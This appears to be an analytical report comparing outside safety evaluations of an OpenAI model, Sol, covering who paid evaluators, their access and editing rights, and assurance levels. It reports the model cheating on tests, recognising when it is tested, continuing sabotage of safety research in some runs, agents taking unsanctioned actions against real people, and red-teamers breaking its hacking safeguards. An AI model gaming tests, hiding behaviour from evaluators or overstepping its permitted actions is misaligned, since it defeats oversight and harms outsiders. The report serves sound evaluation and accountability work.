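OpenAI had the final say over all five outside evaluators because it controlled access to the unreleased model. None of these publications gives the payment terms for an outside test of Sol, so readers have to infer them from each evaluator's general policy. On that basis, OpenAI probably paid Irregular and Apollo, which normally charge for their work, and probably did not pay METR or UK AISI. SecureBio promises a funding statement in every public report, but its web summary on Sol has none, so readers have to look for one in the full technical report.

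| Evaluator | Likely payer | Access to Sol | Who could edit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Full | OpenAI | Outsiders can't check most of its internal tests |
| METR | Donors, with model access from OpenAI | Final version, a version without refusals, raw reasoning, information on internal incidents | OpenAI had to approve the post | No reliable measure of ability; little testing of alignment |
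| UK AISI, as summarised by OpenAI | British taxpayers | Early access, full reasoning, details of the safeguards | Not stated | Test networks much simpler than real ones |
| SecureBio | Not stated in its summary | Several versions, with biology filters off | SecureBio, except for confidential details | Biology only |
| Irregular | Probably OpenAI | A setup without the hacking safeguards used at release | Not stated | Not a test of the model with its safeguards on |
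| Apollo | Probably OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Deception, scheming and sabotage only |

Apollo's income is more mixed than the table suggests. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support, and in January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI models account for 12 of the 16 assessments that Apollo lists. If its fees follow the same pattern, Apollo would find it hard to lose OpenAI as a client. But the list also includes findings that a client wouldn't welcome, such as GPT-5's deceptive behavior in some scenarios. Apollo also declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

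The web posts by METR, SecureBio and Irregular don't give the dates of their access to Sol. For the previous model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio stated that it had access from 2 to 9 April, so readers can judge whether eight days was enough.

OpenAI also had four private organisations attack Sol's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. It gave them unusually detailed access, including the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests, and says it dealt with all their findings before launch. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations, so a reader can't find out what else they sell to OpenAI or ask them whether they agree that their findings were dealt with.

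These web posts also don't list individual conflicts of interest. METR promises to disclose any it can't mitigate, so its silence is slightly more informative than the others'.

### What METR disclosed

METR was the most open about who could edit its report. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that its evaluation "shouldn’t be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

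Irregular published nothing about its review terms, which may have been better or worse than those METR disclosed. It would therefore be careless to mark METR down for its terms and prefer Irregular. If readers penalise disclosure, evaluators will disclose less.

The evidence behind METR's main conclusion also needs checking. METR made three estimates of Sol's time horizon, none of them robust, which ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it scored cheating. The lowest would put Sol roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest would mean Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

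METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its own measurement couldn't support this conclusion, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgement may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company under test.

The summary of this work in OpenAI's system card is fair in that it reports METR's finding of an unusually high rate of cheating, is labeled as OpenAI's own and links to the full report. But it leaves out all three estimates and METR's main worry, which is that a better-behaved successor might only have learned to avoid detection. It also adds OpenAI's suggestion that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence.

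OpenAI's account of Irregular's work leaves out some detail in the same way. OpenAI says Sol found a flaw in a widely used database that let read-only users change and delete data. Irregular, apparently writing about the same flaw, adds that an attacker could run commands on the database server itself. An evaluator's own account, if published, is therefore the better one to read.

### Where the evaluators covered the same ground

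In four areas, at least two bodies measured something similar.

| Subject | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests | METR: the highest detected rate of any public model on its standard setup | UK AISI: 12% of samples in hacking tests, down from 15% for GPT-5.5 |
| Awareness of being tested | OpenAI: slightly more reasoning about grading and monitoring than in GPT-5.5 | Apollo: 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 |
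| Refusing dangerous biology requests | OpenAI: 94% of answers to its most severe prompts were safe | SecureBio: Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts; the best models refuse over 90% |
| Resisting attacks on its hacking safeguards | OpenAI: the best attack from its automated search succeeded 0% of the time after fixes | UK AISI: broke the safeguards in every round, often within hours |

Funding alone does not explain how favourable each result was to OpenAI. OpenAI's own results were the most favourable on the two kinds of safeguards, as its financial interest would suggest. But on awareness of being tested, its result was less favourable than that of Apollo, which it was probably paying. METR and UK AISI, neither of which charges OpenAI, disagreed on whether cheating had increased or decreased.

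Differences between the tests could explain all four rows. For example, METR set software tasks, while the UK AISI figure comes from hacking tasks. METR also notes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. In biology, OpenAI counted any answer that avoided giving dangerous help, even if it wasn't a refusal, and the two bodies used different prompts.

The comparison is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model. A hospital that had read only OpenAI's biology figure would think much better of the safeguards than one that had also read SecureBio's. SecureBio ran that test after Sol's limited release, and OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work doesn't mention it. But OpenAI did publish UK AISI's finding about the hacking safeguards and the institute's expectation that more testing would find similar weaknesses, so it doesn't hide every bad result.

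#### UK AISI's results before and after release

Before release, UK AISI ran Sol ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Sol completed it seven times and GPT-5.5 twice, according to OpenAI's card. But in May, UK AISI had reported three completions in ten for GPT-5.5. The figures may come from different runs or settings. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least seven to two in Sol's favour would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and a gap of at least seven to three about 9% of the time. So a single attempt noticeably changes how strong the evidence is that Sol was better.

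The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it had access and someone directed it to attack. The institute found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In a second test, which placed Sol partway through an act of sabotage, the model actively continued in about 1% of runs. Sol showed awareness of being tested in 9% of the runs in that second test, so it might behave differently in real use.

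On 25 July, 16 days after the system card came out, UK AISI began another hacking test, this time with live internet access. It later reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026) attributes two of these actions to Sol and the rest to another developer's models. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute admitted that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It had not told the agents how they could use the internet.

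The public body deserves credit for publishing its own mistake, although an incident that affected outsiders would have been hard to keep quiet. The episode also shows why readers should look for later reports on the same model. An earlier, smaller sign appeared in the system card, where OpenAI reported that Sol had set off a security alert at UK AISI by running code on an outside service during an impossible task.

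#### Results that nobody published

Readers can compare only what the evaluators and OpenAI chose to release. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it showed the US government what the models could do before the limited launch in June, and that it limited the launch at the government's request. The July card has no section on tests by the US government, and in June the US centre stopped publishing its model assessments. If the centre's staff tested Sol and found something serious, readers of the public reports would not know.

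### How much assurance the reports give

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may have seen too little to support its conclusion. The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade an audit by how much the auditor had to take on trust.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

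None of the evaluators gave its work on Sol a level, so any placing is a judgement. METR's report and UK AISI's tests seem to belong at level 1. METR learned about incidents inside OpenAI, a step towards level 2, but it relied on OpenAI to tell it about them. SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo reach level 1 at most, and only for the dangers they tested. OpenAI's own tests are not on the scale, because the scale is for third-party work.

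Combining five narrow reports doesn't raise the level. The paper warns against judging one part of a system and treating the result as a judgement of the whole. Irregular tested Sol without its hacking safeguards and UK AISI tried to break those safeguards, but neither examined whether OpenAI's managers would delay a release if both tests went badly.

The paper's design principles for a full audit show what is missing.

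| A full audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes it | The outside work on Sol |
|---|---|
| Covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI | Covers misuse and unintended behaviour |
| Examines the company's practices, computers and decision-making | Mostly examines one model |
| Gives auditors access to training processes, company records and staff interviews, as the scope requires | Access mainly to versions of the model, its reasoning and its safeguards |
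| Withdraws a finding when the conditions behind it no longer hold | No expiry conditions in the published summaries |
| Requires auditors to disclose financial relationships and stops companies shopping for a lenient auditor | Payment mostly undisclosed; OpenAI decided who got access |
| Reports results in a standard form, with a level of assurance | A different format from each evaluator, and no levels |

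Some of these gaps would be easy to close by adding one sentence on payment and another on when a finding expires. Company-wide access would be harder, because it requires the kind of agreement that developers were still resisting in October. Apollo argued that month that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify the claims in a developer's case that its model won't scheme. METR's placement inside Anthropic could reach level 2 if it leads to a report on the company as a whole.

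The levels don't determine who should pay. An evaluator paid by the developer could reach level 2, although the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to that arrangement. The paper deserves the same questions as any evaluation. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became normal, though it states that contributing doesn't mean endorsing every claim. These staff are also among the few people who know what current evaluations lack.

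### A study that could isolate the effect of funding

The reports on Sol can't show whether a fee changed a finding, because the five outside bodies differ in subject, access, methods and staff as well as funding.

Swapping tests would be a cheap first step. UK AISI and Irregular could each run the other's hacking tests on the same version of a model, with the same token budget. If the two teams got similar results on each test, the differences between their published findings would probably come from the tests. If their results differed, the cause could be skill, effort or incentives, and would be worth investigating. METR (2026) has made such exchanges easier by letting anyone use Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations. But exact repeats will sometimes be impossible, because Irregular tests models on real products, which become harder to hack once the manufacturer fixes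 a flaw.

Measuring the effect of payment itself would take an experiment. Researchers could train some open-weight models to have a hidden ability (a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one) that appears only with good elicitation, so they would know the right answer in advance. All evaluators would get the same access, time and budget. In half of the evaluations, chosen at random, a client that prefers a clean report would pay and decide whether to hire the evaluator again. In the other half, a pooled fund would pay a flat fee and assign the next job regardless of the result. The researchers would then compare how often evaluators reported the hidden ability under each arrangement.

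Suppose evaluators paid from the pool reported it 80% of the time and those paid by the client 60%. The researchers would need about 80 assignments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 160 assignments would cost $144 million if each were a long engagement at the $900,000 assumed earlier. If each were the $68,000 test from the earlier budget, they would cost about $11 million, which a government or a large foundation could afford.

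The shortage of evaluators is a more serious obstacle than the cost. With only a handful of specialist organisations, each would have to take many assignments, and one unusually strict team could distort the result. The researchers could reduce this problem by having every team work under both payment arrangements and comparing its results under each, as the Gujarat researchers did with audit firms. They might still need more than 160 assignments.

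Evaluators might also behave better than usual if they knew which jobs were part of the experiment. To avoid this, they could agree in advance to receive some planted models among their ordinary jobs and be told which ones only after the study ended.
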